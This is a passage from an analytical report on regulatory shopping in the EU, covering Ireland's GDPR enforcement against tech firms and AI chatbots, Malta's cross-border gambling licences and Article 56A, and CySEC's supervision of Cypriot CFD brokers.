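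The DPC has also sued the EDPB. In December 2022 the EDPB told it to open new investigations into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp processed especially sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. The instruction followed complaints from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna. The DPC argued that the EDPB may settle disputes about a draft decision but may not order a national authority to investigate something new.

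The General Court rejected the DPC's argument on 29 January 2025 and ordered it to pay costs. The court held that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation, and that the EDPB may then require the lead authority to widen it. The ruling matters because Germany's objection in the WhatsApp case had failed for lack of evidence in the file. If the DPC had won, a lead authority could have protected a company by leaving a subject out of its inquiry.

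### The critics and the DPC's answers

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. That May, the European Parliament called on the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. By the end of 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had closed 79% of all the cross-border complaints it had ever handled as lead authority. The two percentages are hard to compare because most of the complaints in the second concern one person's data and can be closed by a settlement.

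Other authorities have sometimes tried to act on their own. In 2021 Hamburg's authority used the GDPR's emergency procedure to ban Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The EDPB (2021) found that Hamburg had not proved a breach or any urgency, and asked the DPC to investigate instead.

In 2023 noyb sued the DPC for leaving parts of its complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp uninvestigated. It withdrew the case on 16 January 2025 and agreed to pay some of the DPC's costs. But less than two weeks later, the General Court ruled that the DPC could not always decide for itself how much to investigate.

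The DPC defends its record by pointing to its caseload, the requirements of fair procedure, and the law on collecting fines. It received 16,160 new cases of all kinds in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and attributes some of the extra work to people drafting complaints with AI tools. It has 295 staff and a budget of about €29 million, a small fraction of what it fined TikTok that year. In 2025 it sent out 92 provisional decisions so that the organisations concerned could comment before it made a final decision.

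The caseload explains why complaints pile up but not the amounts the DPC proposed, since a €225 million fine takes no more staff to write than a €50 million one. The DPC's counterparts wanted a much harsher result on the facts the DPC itself had established, which is one of the better signs of leniency. The DPC may also have been cautious, because in 2020 no authority had much experience of how large a GDPR fine could be and still survive an appeal.

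Fair procedure accounts for some of the delay, and companies make full use of their procedural rights. In 2018 an unnamed person asked Meta for information held in its databases. The DPC did not send Meta a preliminary draft of its decision until October 2025, and in December Meta went to court over the draft. The unpaid fines result from an Irish law that the DPC has no power to change. The DPC has no financial interest in the outcome, because any money it collects goes to the Irish treasury. The treasury would gain €4 billion if the courts upheld every fine, so leniency would benefit Ireland financially only if strictness drove companies away.

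The choice of a new commissioner revived doubts about the DPC's independence. Niamh Sweeney, who became the third member of the DPC's leadership in October 2025, had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, and both noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to her appointment. Their concern is understandable because Meta has been the subject of most of the DPC's large decisions. However, Sweeney is one of three commissioners, and the DPC had made all its large decisions against Meta before she arrived, so her appointment cannot explain why the early fines were low. A better test of the DPC's independence will be how it handles its open inquiries into Meta, and whether she takes part in them.

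### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against a chatbot. It opened a case on its own initiative after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then lifted the ban in April in exchange for a list of changes. The Garante could move this quickly because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so every national authority could act on its own territory.

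OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug and six days before the ban, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The Garante notified OpenAI of suspected breaches three weeks before the DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024.

After the recognition, other authorities with open cases against OpenAI sent their files to Dublin. The Garante sent only the part of its file on violations it considered ongoing. It kept those it considered finished before February 2024, such as OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 data breach. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the finished violations and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

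The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that establish themselves in the EU while a case is under way. Under that opinion, the case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had not made one by February 2024, so it should have transferred everything.

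The judge saw no legal basis for the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing breaches. The opinion states that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, but she took this as a remark about how often it arises. She added that the distinction would require a court to analyse the breaches in detail before it could tell which authority was competent to rule on them. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

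In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga object that the ruling, by shutting out the Garante, could leave nobody in charge. They argue that a lead authority derives its power from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there, and suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

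The judge's rule does have practical merits, because the date of a final decision is easy to establish and the rule prevents two authorities from claiming the same case. The 2019 opinion also assumes that the new lead authority will continue the proceedings it inherits, which would make little sense if that authority could not conclude them. But Christakis and Monga are right that no one has yet shown this to work for a breach that ended before the company arrived. The Garante's fine was the only final GDPR decision about the launch of ChatGPT that any European authority had published, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI did not have to pay the fine while the case was running, because the Rome court suspended it in March 2025 in return for a bank or insurance guarantee. Appeals therefore delay fines in Italy too.

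The ruling also affects DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. When Christakis and Monga wrote, about a dozen European authorities were investigating it separately because it had no establishment in the EU, and satisfying the friendliest authority would not have ended the other investigations. If the Rome court is right, though, DeepSeek could end all these cases by opening an office in one member state and having the authority there recognise it before any of the others reaches a final decision.

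An empty office should not be enough to move a case to a country's regulator, since the EDPB requires that the company actually make its decisions about personal data there. But the authority that would gain the case may well be the first to examine the company's claim. The Rome judge counted from the date of the DPC's letter to OpenAI and did not ask where OpenAI made its decisions.

X has its European base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead data protection regulator for its chatbot, Grok. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the model (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year.

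In January 2026 a non-profit in Paris found that Grok was producing sexualised images of real women and children (Kapoor, 2026, *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes*). Grok generated an estimated three million such images within days, according to reports cited by The Journal. After several weeks of contact with the company, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry on 17 February. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for using people's data in this way, whether it assessed the risks, and whether it designed the tool to protect people.

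The DPC took several weeks to open its inquiry, which is slow compared with the ten days the Garante needed to ban ChatGPT. The Garante, however, was taking an emergency measure and did not have to coordinate with anyone. By the time the DPC acted, the European Commission had opened its own investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, according to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC launches probe into X’s Grok images* (2026). That law lets the Commission supervise the largest online platforms directly, so X's choice of Dublin gave it less protection from that investigation. By February 2026 X faced five large DPC inquiries.

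### Did the companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

Most of the Big Tech companies came to Ireland before the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had much power over them. Apple opened a factory in Cork in 1980, Google set up its European headquarters in Dublin in 2003, and Facebook followed in 2008. The GDPR's one-stop shop did not exist until 2018. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* attributes the companies' arrival to Irish taxes and treats the DPC's role as a consequence. This is plausible, though a trade publication is not strong evidence for it. Given these dates, the companies that came before 2018 were not shopping for a regulator in the sense used here.

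The companies did benefit from the change, however. The Dutch authority investigated WhatsApp in 2012, when an American company ran the service. After an Irish company took over and the GDPR applied, it could only object to the Irish regulator's draft decision.

The motives of the later arrivals are harder to judge, because they knew who would supervise them. TikTok's Irish company took on responsibility for European users' data in July 2020, and OpenAI created its own Irish company in 2023. OpenAI was unlikely to be trying to escape the Italian ban, because the Garante had not yet imposed it. The new company was probably not a response to the ChatGPT bug either, since it was created four days later and companies rarely plan a European subsidiary that quickly. Dublin also offered a large pool of technology workers, the English language and the tax rate that had drawn the earlier companies.

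If OpenAI did compare regulators, it would have found mixed evidence about Ireland. By March 2023 the DPC had imposed more than €1 billion in fines, which should have deterred a company looking for leniency, but it had collected less than €20 million, which would have made Ireland more attractive.

Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn have also kept their Irish companies and are fighting their fines in the Irish courts. The dates suggest they may have come to Ireland for reasons other than its regulator. But a company has little need to move away from a strict regulator if it can spend five or more years in court before it pays.

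## What happened when Malta licensed online gambling for the rest of Europe?

The GDPR makes Ireland the lead regulator in Big Tech's data protection cases, but no EU law gave Malta the similar role it took on in online gambling. The EU has never harmonised gambling law, so each member state decides which games are allowed on its territory and who may offer them, and a licence from one state does not automatically entitle an operator to serve the others. Malta nevertheless issues licences that, in its view, allow companies to take bets from players in other member states. Courts in Austria and Germany disagreed and ordered companies to repay players' losses. In 2023 Malta changed its law so that its own courts would refuse to enforce those orders.

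### A licence for players abroad

Malta calls its gaming licence a "point-of-supply" licence because it covers gambling that a company supplies from Malta, wherever the player is. The Malta Gaming Authority's *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* traces this design to Malta's accession to the EU. An operator may serve players in other countries if it has a "justifiable legal basis" and follows Maltese rules, which require it to protect players' deposits, keep minors out and advertise fairly. The authority applies these rules wherever the players live.

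The fullest account of Malta's position is *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (Emiliou, 2026). An advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) proposes a solution to a case before the judges decide it. The opinion explains that the EU treaties guarantee the freedom to provide services across borders, and that a member state may restrict it only for good reasons and in a proportionate way. Malta expects an operator to check a country's gambling law against that standard before entering the market. If the operator concludes that the law is "unjustifiably restrictive", Malta considers it free to offer its games there. The company that stands to profit therefore decides whether another country's law applies to it before any court has looked at the matter.

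Austria, for example, reserves online gambling to a state monopoly, but a Maltese casino could decide that the monopoly was disproportionate and accept Austrian players anyway. Operators also actively sought foreign players. Emiliou mentions German-language websites, national domain names and advertising in the target countries, and he notes that many operators had set up in Malta to serve mainly players abroad.

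The gambling operators' motives are easier to identify than those of the technology companies in Dublin, since the licence was part of what Malta had to offer. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta for Non-Compliance* (2025) quotes a 2025 EUobserver investigation that also mentions a favourable climate for companies and names PokerStars, Betsson and Unibet among the brands whose owners benefit from Maltese law. The operators were also choosing between different rules, whereas a company that shops for a data protection authority can choose only between enforcers of the same rules.

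The Maltese government told the Court that gambling accounted for about 7% of the country's economy and 5.2% of its jobs in 2023. The industry fits the incentive argument unusually well, because the jobs and revenue are in Malta and most of the players who lose money live elsewhere.

In 2010, years before the dispute over refunds, the Court of Justice rejected Malta's reading of EU law and held that no member state has to recognise another's gambling licences. Malta had argued that its own supervision protected players well enough to make a second set of rules unnecessary. The Court replied that countries differ in their moral and cultural attitudes to gambling, and that none of them has to rely on checks by foreign authorities using systems it does not control. EU legislators had also left online gambling out of the 2000 directive on electronic commerce, which puts many other online services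 under the control of the provider's home state.

Malta was partly right. The Court found fault with Germany's monopoly on sports betting in two judgments in 2010, and Emiliou accepts that parts of some national gambling laws are hard to reconcile with the treaties. But a country whose gambling rules break EU law does not automatically have to admit Maltese operators, because it may reform the rules without opening its market to everyone.

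### Players who asked for their money back

The operators' serious trouble came from individual players, who sued to recover their losses. In Austria and Germany, a gambling contract with an operator that lacks the required local licence is generally void, so players can reclaim their lost stakes. EU rules on jurisdiction let consumers sue a foreign company in their own country's courts if it targeted that country. The operators argued that the national bans breached EU law, but most courts rejected this and ordered refunds. Courts in Sweden and the Netherlands have also ruled against Maltese companies.

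Few people would sue a foreign casino over a few hundred euros, so specialised companies pay for the lawsuits and take a share of whatever the player recovers. One of them, Spielerschutz Sigma in Austria, has won many judgments for its clients. Emiliou refers to thousands of claims, some for large amounts. In one case an Austrian court ordered the operator Mr Green to repay €62,878, according to Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure*.

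Through these claims, players can punish a company without the help of any regulator, which is harder under the GDPR's one-stop shop. The strength of the deterrent depends on how many players sue. Suppose an operator wins €100 million (an invented figure) from players in a country where it has no licence. If players with a fifth of the losses sue and win, it repays €20 million and keeps €80 million, less legal costs. Breaking the ban is still profitable at that rate, but it would be much less profitable if claims covered most of the losses.

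The Maltese government calls the claims opportunistic because a player can keep any winnings and go to court only after losing. The objection has some merit, since a gambler who expects a refund has a reason to bet more. However, an operator can avoid the problem by staying out of countries that ban its games, and national courts can still reject a claim if their own law penalises bad faith. Emiliou also thinks that refunds may be disproportionate in some situations, which he would leave courts to identify case by case.

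### Article 56A

A refund judgment is of little use if the operator keeps its money in Malta and Maltese courts will not enforce it. Under the EU's Brussels I bis regulation, a court judgment from one member state takes effect in all the others without any special procedure. The court asked to enforce it may not re-examine whether it was right, and can refuse only on a few grounds, including that recognition would be "manifestly contrary to public policy" in its country.

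Malta's government tabled Bill 55, an amendment to the Gaming Act, in April 2023. Lawyers from Austria and Germany complained to the European Commission in May, and the Maltese Parliament passed the bill in June. It added Article 56A, which sets out two rules as matters of public policy. The first bars legal action against a licensee, its staff or its senior officers over gambling services if the action undermines the legality of services under a Maltese licence and concerns activity that Maltese law allows. The second requires Maltese courts to refuse to recognise or enforce any foreign judgment from such an action.

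The Malta Gaming Authority denies that this is a blanket ban. In *MGA addresses queries on 'Bill 55' following recent remarks in the media*, it describes Article 56A as an interpretation of the existing public policy exception and says the article applies only to actions that meet both conditions. A player suing over unpaid winnings, for instance, would probably not be challenging the legality of the service, so a judgment in that case could still be enforceable.

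The two conditions are less of a limit than they seem, though. Players were bringing thousands of claims that an operator had no Austrian licence, and such a claim meets both conditions whenever the operator has followed Maltese rules. Article 56A also decides in advance for a whole class of judgments, whereas the exception in Brussels I bis requires a judge to consider what is wrong with a particular judgment.

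A Maltese court first refused to enforce an Austrian judgment in a case funded by Spielerschutz Sigma on 1 August 2023, less than two months after the change in the law. In February 2025 Malta's Court of Appeal refused to enforce two more. Spielerschutz Sigma has complained that enforcement cases in Malta can take months or years to reach a first decision. Emiliou did not think a wait of more than six months necessarily breaks EU law, but warned that long, unexplained inactivity by a court amounts in practice to a refusal.

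### The Commission and the Court

On 18 June 2025 the European Commission sent Malta a letter of formal notice, the first step in a procedure against a member state that it suspects of breaking EU law. The Commission's *June infringements package* (2025) objects that Maltese courts must systematically refuse other countries' judgments against licensed gaming companies. It also accuses Malta of discouraging foreigners from suing these companies in Maltese courts, although EU rules make those courts the normal place to sue a company based there. Malta had two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can issue a reasoned opinion, and then take Malta to the Court of Justice if the country does not comply.

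*CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law* (Halvorsen, 2026) reported that the infringement case was still open on 22 November 2026, 17 months after the letter. While it remains open, Maltese courts can keep refusing refund judgments. During those 17 months, the Court of Justice ruled against the operators in three of the four gambling cases it decided on referral from national courts.

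In the first, Wunner, an Austrian player who had lost money with a Maltese company sued its two directors personally. The company was by then in liquidation. The directors argued that the Austrian courts lacked jurisdiction because the alleged damage and the event that caused it had both occurred in Malta. On 15 January 2026 the Court held that a player suffers the loss in the country where they habitually live, so Austrian law governed the claim. It also held that the directors' alleged liability came from Austria's ban on unlicensed gambling, not from company law, so they could not rely on an exclusion for company matters.

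Terence Cassar, a lawyer with the Maltese firm GTG, notes that the ruling left open whether Article 56A is lawful (*CJEU Clarifies Applicable Law For Online Gambling Torts*, 2026). The article also covers an operator's senior officers, so a Maltese court would presumably refuse to enforce a judgment against the directors. But a director may have a house or bank account in another member state, where the article has no effect. The Malta Gaming Authority called the ruling "definitely impactful" but not unexpected.

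The second case, European Lotto and Betting, dealt with the licence itself and came from a court in Malta. A player in Germany had lost money between 2019 and 2021 on virtual slot machines and bets on lottery results, both of which German law then prohibited. He assigned his claim to a company, which sued the two Maltese operators there. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026), the CJEU held on 16 April that a member state may prohibit such games even if the operator holds a licence elsewhere and its home state pursues similar aims. A state may also treat contracts that breach the ban as void and let players reclaim their stakes.

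Germany replaced its general ban with a licensing system in July 2021, but this did not help the operators, because the Court held that a country may relax its rules in a controlled way without giving up the legal consequences of the earlier ban. Operators cannot easily avoid those consequences through their terms and conditions either. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU rules that online gambling licences carry no cross-border protection* (2026) points out that a clause choosing the operator's home law does not deprive consumers of the mandatory protections of their own law. The firm now advises operators to check their legal position in each market. The judgment also binds the Maltese court that asked the question.

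A third case tested the validity of Article 56A indirectly, through a dispute over legal advice. In July 2023, Spielerschutz Sigma paid €5,000 for a legal opinion on the new article. Its lawyers concluded that the article was so clearly contrary to EU law that Maltese courts could not conceivably apply it. When a Maltese court applied it four weeks later, the company sued the lawyers for bad advice, and the commercial court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice whether they had been right about EU law.

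Emiliou delivered his opinion a week after the European Lotto judgment. He advised the Court not to answer, but added that if it did, his view was that Article 56A was "manifestly incompatible" with Brussels I bis. The Commission and every participating government except Malta's agreed. He argued that if an Austrian court misapplies EU law, the operator has to appeal in Austria, and a Maltese court may not correct the mistake by ignoring the final judgment. In his view, the public policy exception applies only to extreme cases, such as open discrimination by nationality with no arguable justification, and Malta could not presume that every judgment against its licensees was such a case.

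Malta also argued that its constitution requires the state to encourage private enterprise, and that foreign judgments undermine the licences on which its industry relies. Emiliou answered that Malta may regulate gambling as liberally as it likes at home, but that this does not let it liberalise gambling in Austria. He thought the real purpose of Article 56A was to protect an industry that the government calls essential, and the Court has already held that economic damage is not a reason to refuse to recognise a foreign judgment. Malta could have taken Austria or Germany to the Court of Justice if it believed either country was breaking EU law.

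On 19 November 2026 the judges declined to answer, as Advocate General Emiliou had advised in his non-binding opinion. The CJEU's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026) explains that the Vienna court can decide the case without knowing whether Article 56A is lawful, because under Austrian law the lawyers are not liable if their advice was reasonably defensible when they gave it. An Austrian lawyer told a trade magazine that the case was rumoured to be made up (Goldsmith (2026), in *Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question*), but Emiliou had found no clear signs of that.

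The Court has therefore not ruled on whether Article 56A is lawful. A Maltese court considering a refund judgment could still refer the same questions, which would clearly be relevant to its case. Otherwise, a ruling depends on the Commission taking Malta to court.

### Ways around the Maltese courts

The remaining ruling, in the Mr Green case, gives players some help in the meantime. The Austrian who had won €62,878 applied for a European Account Preservation Order, which lets a court in one member state freeze a debtor's bank accounts in another. The applicant has to show a real risk that the money will otherwise be harder to recover. On 21 May 2026 the Court of Justice held that a judge may take into account a law in the debtor's home state that could obstruct enforcement. The debtor's conduct from several years earlier may also count, according to iGamingCapital.mt's *CJEU ruling could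 make it easier for EU players to freeze*.

Courts elsewhere have thus come to treat Malta's attempt to protect its operators as a reason to freeze the operators' money. These orders work best against accounts outside Malta, since a player who finds money in a Maltese bank would still need a Maltese court to enforce the judgment. Austrian courts have also ordered Austrian banks to pay out.

Austria now plans to use access to its market to get the judgments paid. Illum's *Il-Qorti Ewropea ma tiddeċidix* reports that on 24 November 2026 the finance committee of its parliament approved amendments that would replace the present system with licences for several operators. Applicants would have to pay any outstanding taxes, possibly going back 20 years, and honour final judgments on players' losses. The licence would cost €370,000, and gross gaming revenue would be taxed at 45%. Companies now operating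 in Austria without a licence would have to stop by the end of 2026 to be eligible, then wait nine months for the first licences to take effect.

The terms may still change. Malta has sent a formal objection, called a detailed opinion, so Austria cannot adopt the law before 7 December and must explain its response (Tupikova (2026), in *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*). This is a lawful way for Malta to defend its industry, unlike Article 56A if Emiliou is right.

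If the plan goes ahead, an operator with unpaid Austrian judgments will have to choose between the protection of Article 56A and a legal business in Austria. The plan would give Austria no leverage over operators that are willing to leave or prefer to continue without a licence, and their former customers would still depend on frozen accounts and the Commission to recover their money.

Malta could not make its gambling licence valid across the EU on its own. Other member states could still apply their own gambling laws, and their residents could sue at home without waiting for a regulator in either country. But because Malta controlled its own courts, it could block payment of the resulting judgments from assets on the island for more than three years. Austria can set conditions for entry to its gambling market because EU law never obliged it to accept a Maltese licence. It could not do the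 same to a crypto firm licensed in Malta, because MiCA gives that firm a passport to operate across the EU.

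## What happened when Cyprus licensed brokers for the rest of Europe?

EU law gives investment firms a passport, so a broker licensed in Cyprus can serve customers across the EU, a right that Malta's casinos only claimed to have. The EU has also harmonised the rules for investment services, so a broker that settles in Cyprus can hope only for looser enforcement. This makes Cyprus the closest match, of the three small states, to the worry that AI companies will settle where the AI Act is enforced least strictly.

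Cyprus has about a million inhabitants, 0.2% of the EU's population. In 2024 its firms served 3.6 million private clients in other countries, about a third of all such clients in the European Economic Area, according to ESMA's *Report On the 2024 Cross-border provision of investment services to retail clients* (2025). Cyprus hosted 79 of the 370 firms providing these cross-border services, more than any other country. The Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission (CySEC) supervises nearly all of the 79.

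### How the passport works

The passport comes from MiFID II, the 2014 directive governing investment firms. A firm gets a licence from its home authority, then notifies that authority of the countries where it wants to do business. The authority has a month to pass the notification on, and the firm can start selling once it has done so. Several authorities said the directive gives them no formal power to hold back a notification when they have doubts about a firm, according to ESMA's *Peer review on supervision of cross-border activities of investment firms* (2022).

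For that review, a committee of ESMA staff and national supervisors examined the authorities of Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands over the two years to August 2020. At the time, CySEC supervised 239 investment firms. Of these, 230 had notified it that they wanted to use the passport, and 164 were doing business abroad, mostly in Germany, Italy and Spain.

Most of the firms, 148 of the 239, dealt in contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD is a bet on the price of something the client never buys, such as a currency or a share. The client puts down a fraction of its value but gains or loses on the full value. With leverage of 30:1, a €1,000 deposit controls a €30,000 position, so a 1% rise in the price earns the client €300 and a 3.3% fall wipes out the deposit. Brokers often take the other side of the bet and then earn what the client loses.

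A binary option is a simpler bet that, say, a share will be above a certain price at a certain time, and it pays the client a fixed sum if it is. In a hypothetical bet where a €100 stake returns €180 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, the client has to be right about 56% of the time to break even. A client who is right half the time loses an average of €10 per bet.

National studies found that 74% to 89% of private investors lose money on CFDs, with average losses ranging from €1,600 to €29,000, according to RPC's *ESMA cracks down on the sale of binary options and CFDs*. These figures cover CFDs in several countries, so they don't show whether clients of Cypriot firms did worse than others.

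Some Cypriot firms sold such products to strangers abroad by telephone. CySEC told licence applicants that they could not use call centres or introducing brokers (intermediaries who bring in clients) to offer services in the EU. ESMA's reviewers welcomed this rule but found that some existing firms were ignoring it. They also found no evidence that any of the six authorities monitored advertising in languages other than its own and English. A Cypriot firm could therefore advertise in Spanish to savers in Spain with little chance that CySEC would read the advertisement.

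### What the client's own supervisor can do

If a Spanish client complains to the Spanish supervisor, the supervisor can forward the complaint to CySEC and ask for information. PwC's *ESMA Review on the Supervision of Cross-Border Investment Services in the EU* explains that the Spanish supervisor cannot supervise the firm itself or impose extra requirements on it. But if the firm opens a branch in Spain, the Spanish supervisor oversees how the branch treats its clients. A firm that prefers to deal only with CySEC can avoid this by selling online and by telephone.

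Article 86 of MiFID II gives host authorities an emergency power. A host authority with "clear and demonstrable grounds" for believing that a firm is breaking the rules must first refer its findings to the home authority. If the home authority's measures are inadequate and the firm keeps harming investors as a result, the host authority can act itself, for example by stopping the firm from making new deals in the host country.

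The standard of proof is hard to meet because the best evidence is in the firm's own records, which a host authority has no direct power to demand. ESMA's reviewers concluded that the standard may be unattainable, and noted that ESMA had already sent the Commission proposed changes. None of the four authorities they assessed as hosts used the power in the two years under review. The German and Dutch authorities had cases that might have justified it, but either the home authority or the firm acted first. Investor representatives told the reviewers that clients often do not realise that a foreign authority is responsible for the firm they are dealing with.

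Because the host authorities could do little alone, they pressed CySEC together. From 2015 until July 2018, when the group closed, ESMA chaired a joint group of CySEC and other national authorities to deal with Cypriot firms that raised serious concerns in other countries.

### ESMA restricts the products

In 2018 ESMA shifted its attention from the firms to their products. A new EU law let it restrict a financial product across the Union for three months at a time, and it first used this power on binary options and CFDs. It banned the sale of binary options to retail clients, the private investors MiFID II protects most. For CFDs, it capped leverage at levels ranging from 30:1 for major currency pairs to 2:1 for the most volatile assets. At 2:1, the price has to halve to wipe out the client's deposit.

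The measures also prevented clients from losing more than they had put in and restricted the incentives brokers could offer them. Each broker had to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that had lost money in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *CFDs And Retail Clients*. ESMA applied the CFD rules from 1 August 2018 and renewed them until 2019, by which time most national authorities had adopted similar rules.

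ESMA could impose the limits without showing that a particular firm had broken a rule and without waiting for CySEC. The limits applied to every broker in the EU, so no firm could escape them by moving to another member state. They also reduced the damage that a badly supervised firm could do to each client.

CySEC was still responsible for checking that Cypriot firms obeyed the rules. The peer review covers two years, starting one month after the CFD limits took effect, and CySEC recorded thousands of complaints in that time.

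The restrictions protected only retail clients, and some clients can ask a firm to treat them as professionals. DLA Piper (2018) noted that firms could still sell binary options to clients who did so, and that worries remained about sellers based outside the EU. ESMA's chair at the time, Steven Maijoor, told a stakeholder meeting that the new powers would also cover offers from outside. That may be true in law, but a European supervisor can do little to a firm with no office, licence or bank account in the EU.

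The best argument for a tolerant supervisor in Cyprus is that a broker that loses its licence there may move offshore and keep selling to the same people, who would then have no leverage limits and no authority to complain to. This is a good reason to offer brokers a licence, but a weaker reason to let a firm that repeatedly breaks the rules keep one, because the passport gives that firm lawful access to 30 countries and an official status that an offshore seller lacks.

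### What the reviewers found at CySEC

CySEC supervised far more cross-border business than the other authorities, but this explains only part of the difference in complaints.

| Home authority | Investment firms active abroad | Complaints about cross-border business | Requests from other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | 164 | 4,194 | 372 |
| Malta | 26 | at least 147 | at least 6 |
| Luxembourg | 52 | 96 | 31 |
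| Netherlands | not known | 52 | 2 |
| Germany | 203 | 15 | 19 |
| Czech Republic | 10 | 1 | 14 |

Cyprus had about 26 complaints per firm active abroad. Malta had about six, or perhaps twice that, since its regulator could supply figures for only half the period. Germany had more firms active abroad than Cyprus and almost no complaints, although many of its firms had only a few foreign clients. Cyprus's regulator, CySEC, often answered other authorities late, and in several cases its late reply contained only further questions. It could not tell the reviewers its average response time.

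ESMA's reviewers attributed CySEC's poor results to a shortage of staff and a weak approach to the firms it did examine. CySEC had the equivalent of 13 full-time staff for ongoing supervision, investigations and enforcement. Each supervisor was responsible on average for 30 firms that CySEC classed as high or medium-high risk, which leaves about a week per firm in a working year of 220 days. CySEC aimed to investigate each of these firms once a year but did not manage it. Its plan for 2020 listed 83 of them and scheduled on-site visits to 17.

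Only the German authority had fewer supervisors per firm than CySEC, and it relied on outside auditors to examine firms every year. CySEC had known about its shortage since at least 2017, when an earlier ESMA review raised it. Its staff described difficult negotiations with the Ministry of Finance over new posts, and the new staff it eventually got started work in October 2021. The government therefore bears part of the responsibility. But CySEC gets much of its budget from fees it sets itself, and it had not mentioned staffing as a problem when ESMA studied the independence of national authorities.

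More staff would not have changed how CySEC dealt with breaches it had already proved. In the two years under review, it established 38 infringements connected with cross-border business. It imposed four sanctions, agreed 16 settlements, and closed 11 cases without formal action despite finding a breach. The sanctions and settlements totalled just over €3 million, or about €150,000 each. Ninety-five clients who each lost €1,600, the bottom of the range in the national studies, would together lose about that much, and Cypriot firms often had thousands of clients abroad.

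More than half the cases that led to a penalty, a settlement or the surrender of a licence involved firms that CySEC also disciplined in other years, often for similar failures. CySEC suspended one firm for two weeks, partly because the firm had not fixed the problems covered by a settlement the year before, and then suspended it for two more months.

Another case is harder to explain by a lack of time. CySEC's supervisors were worried about a firm that kept using aggressive telephone practices. At first they believed it would comply only if it changed its business model and stopped calling clients, except to welcome new ones or when a client asked for help. In the end CySEC reminded the firm of its duties and accepted an internal auditor's report and a declaration of compliance signed by the whole board.

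CySEC's weak action against proven breaches is a sign of leniency, but it was still the most active enforcer of the six authorities. The Dutch authority took one enforcement measure over cross-border business in the same period, and the Maltese took none. The German, Czech and Luxembourg authorities did not identify any breaches. ESMA's reviewers linked this to how little those authorities had looked, and warned that violations might be going undetected. CySEC was also the only one of the six to reject any licence applications, turning down five. Even so, it did far too little for the amount of risky business it supervised.

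The reviewers assessed each authority in seven areas. They gave their lowest mark, "not meeting expectations", only twice, both times to CySEC, for its arrangements for ongoing supervision and for its day-to-day supervision. CySEC got the top mark for one task, processing the notifications that allow firms to start selling abroad.

### Did the brokers choose Cyprus for its regulator?

Brokers need a licence to operate, so a broker that picks a home state knowingly picks its supervisor too, unlike most of the technology companies that settled in Ireland. Every firm that applied for a licence in Cyprus during the review period planned to sell abroad. The Cypriot market is tiny, so local customers cannot have been the attraction.

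The reviewers did not ask the firms about their motives, though, and low taxes or cheap professional services could also explain the choice. They asked how the authorities apply the rule in MiFID II's preamble against jurisdiction shopping, which covers firms that avoid a stricter state where they do most of their business. The German, Dutch and Czech authorities check whether most of an applicant's business will be in the home state. CySEC and its Maltese counterpart ask firms why they chose the country, but reported that most of the firms they license plan to operate in several countries without focusing on any one.

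A firm with a fifth of its clients in each of five countries therefore does not fit the description in the preamble, however few clients it has at home. The rule was written for cases like a German broker that moves to Cyprus to sell to Germans, and it hardly affects a broker that uses Cyprus to sell across Europe. ESMA's reviewers noted that the criteria were very broad and that the reasons authorities accepted varied between countries.

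### CySEC's answer, and the follow-up

ESMA responded to the findings with two formal recommendations to CySEC, the first time it had addressed any to a single authority, according to AGPLAW's *ESMA Recommendations to CySEC*. CySEC was to add 30 to 40 people to its supervisory teams and adopt a plan for closer supervision of its riskiest firms, including removing licences where necessary. ESMA would judge the plan partly by whether complaints and requests from other authorities fell significantly. Such recommendations are not binding, but an authority must say whether it will comply. CySEC agreed to comply, according to FX News Group's *CySEC agrees to beef up supervision as per ESMA recommendations*.

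In its defence, CySEC told ESMA that it had increased its staff by 28% over the previous 18 months, was buying a tool to monitor online advertising, and was imposing increasingly severe penalties, including the withdrawal of licences. It thought parts of the review did not do justice to its work, such as its long correspondence with other authorities, and suggested that an in-person visit would have given a better picture than the video meetings held during the pandemic. It added in a public statement, quoted in *CySEC Comments on Recent Peer Review Made by ESMA* (Erazo, 2022), that it had long been aware of the risks of cross-border business.

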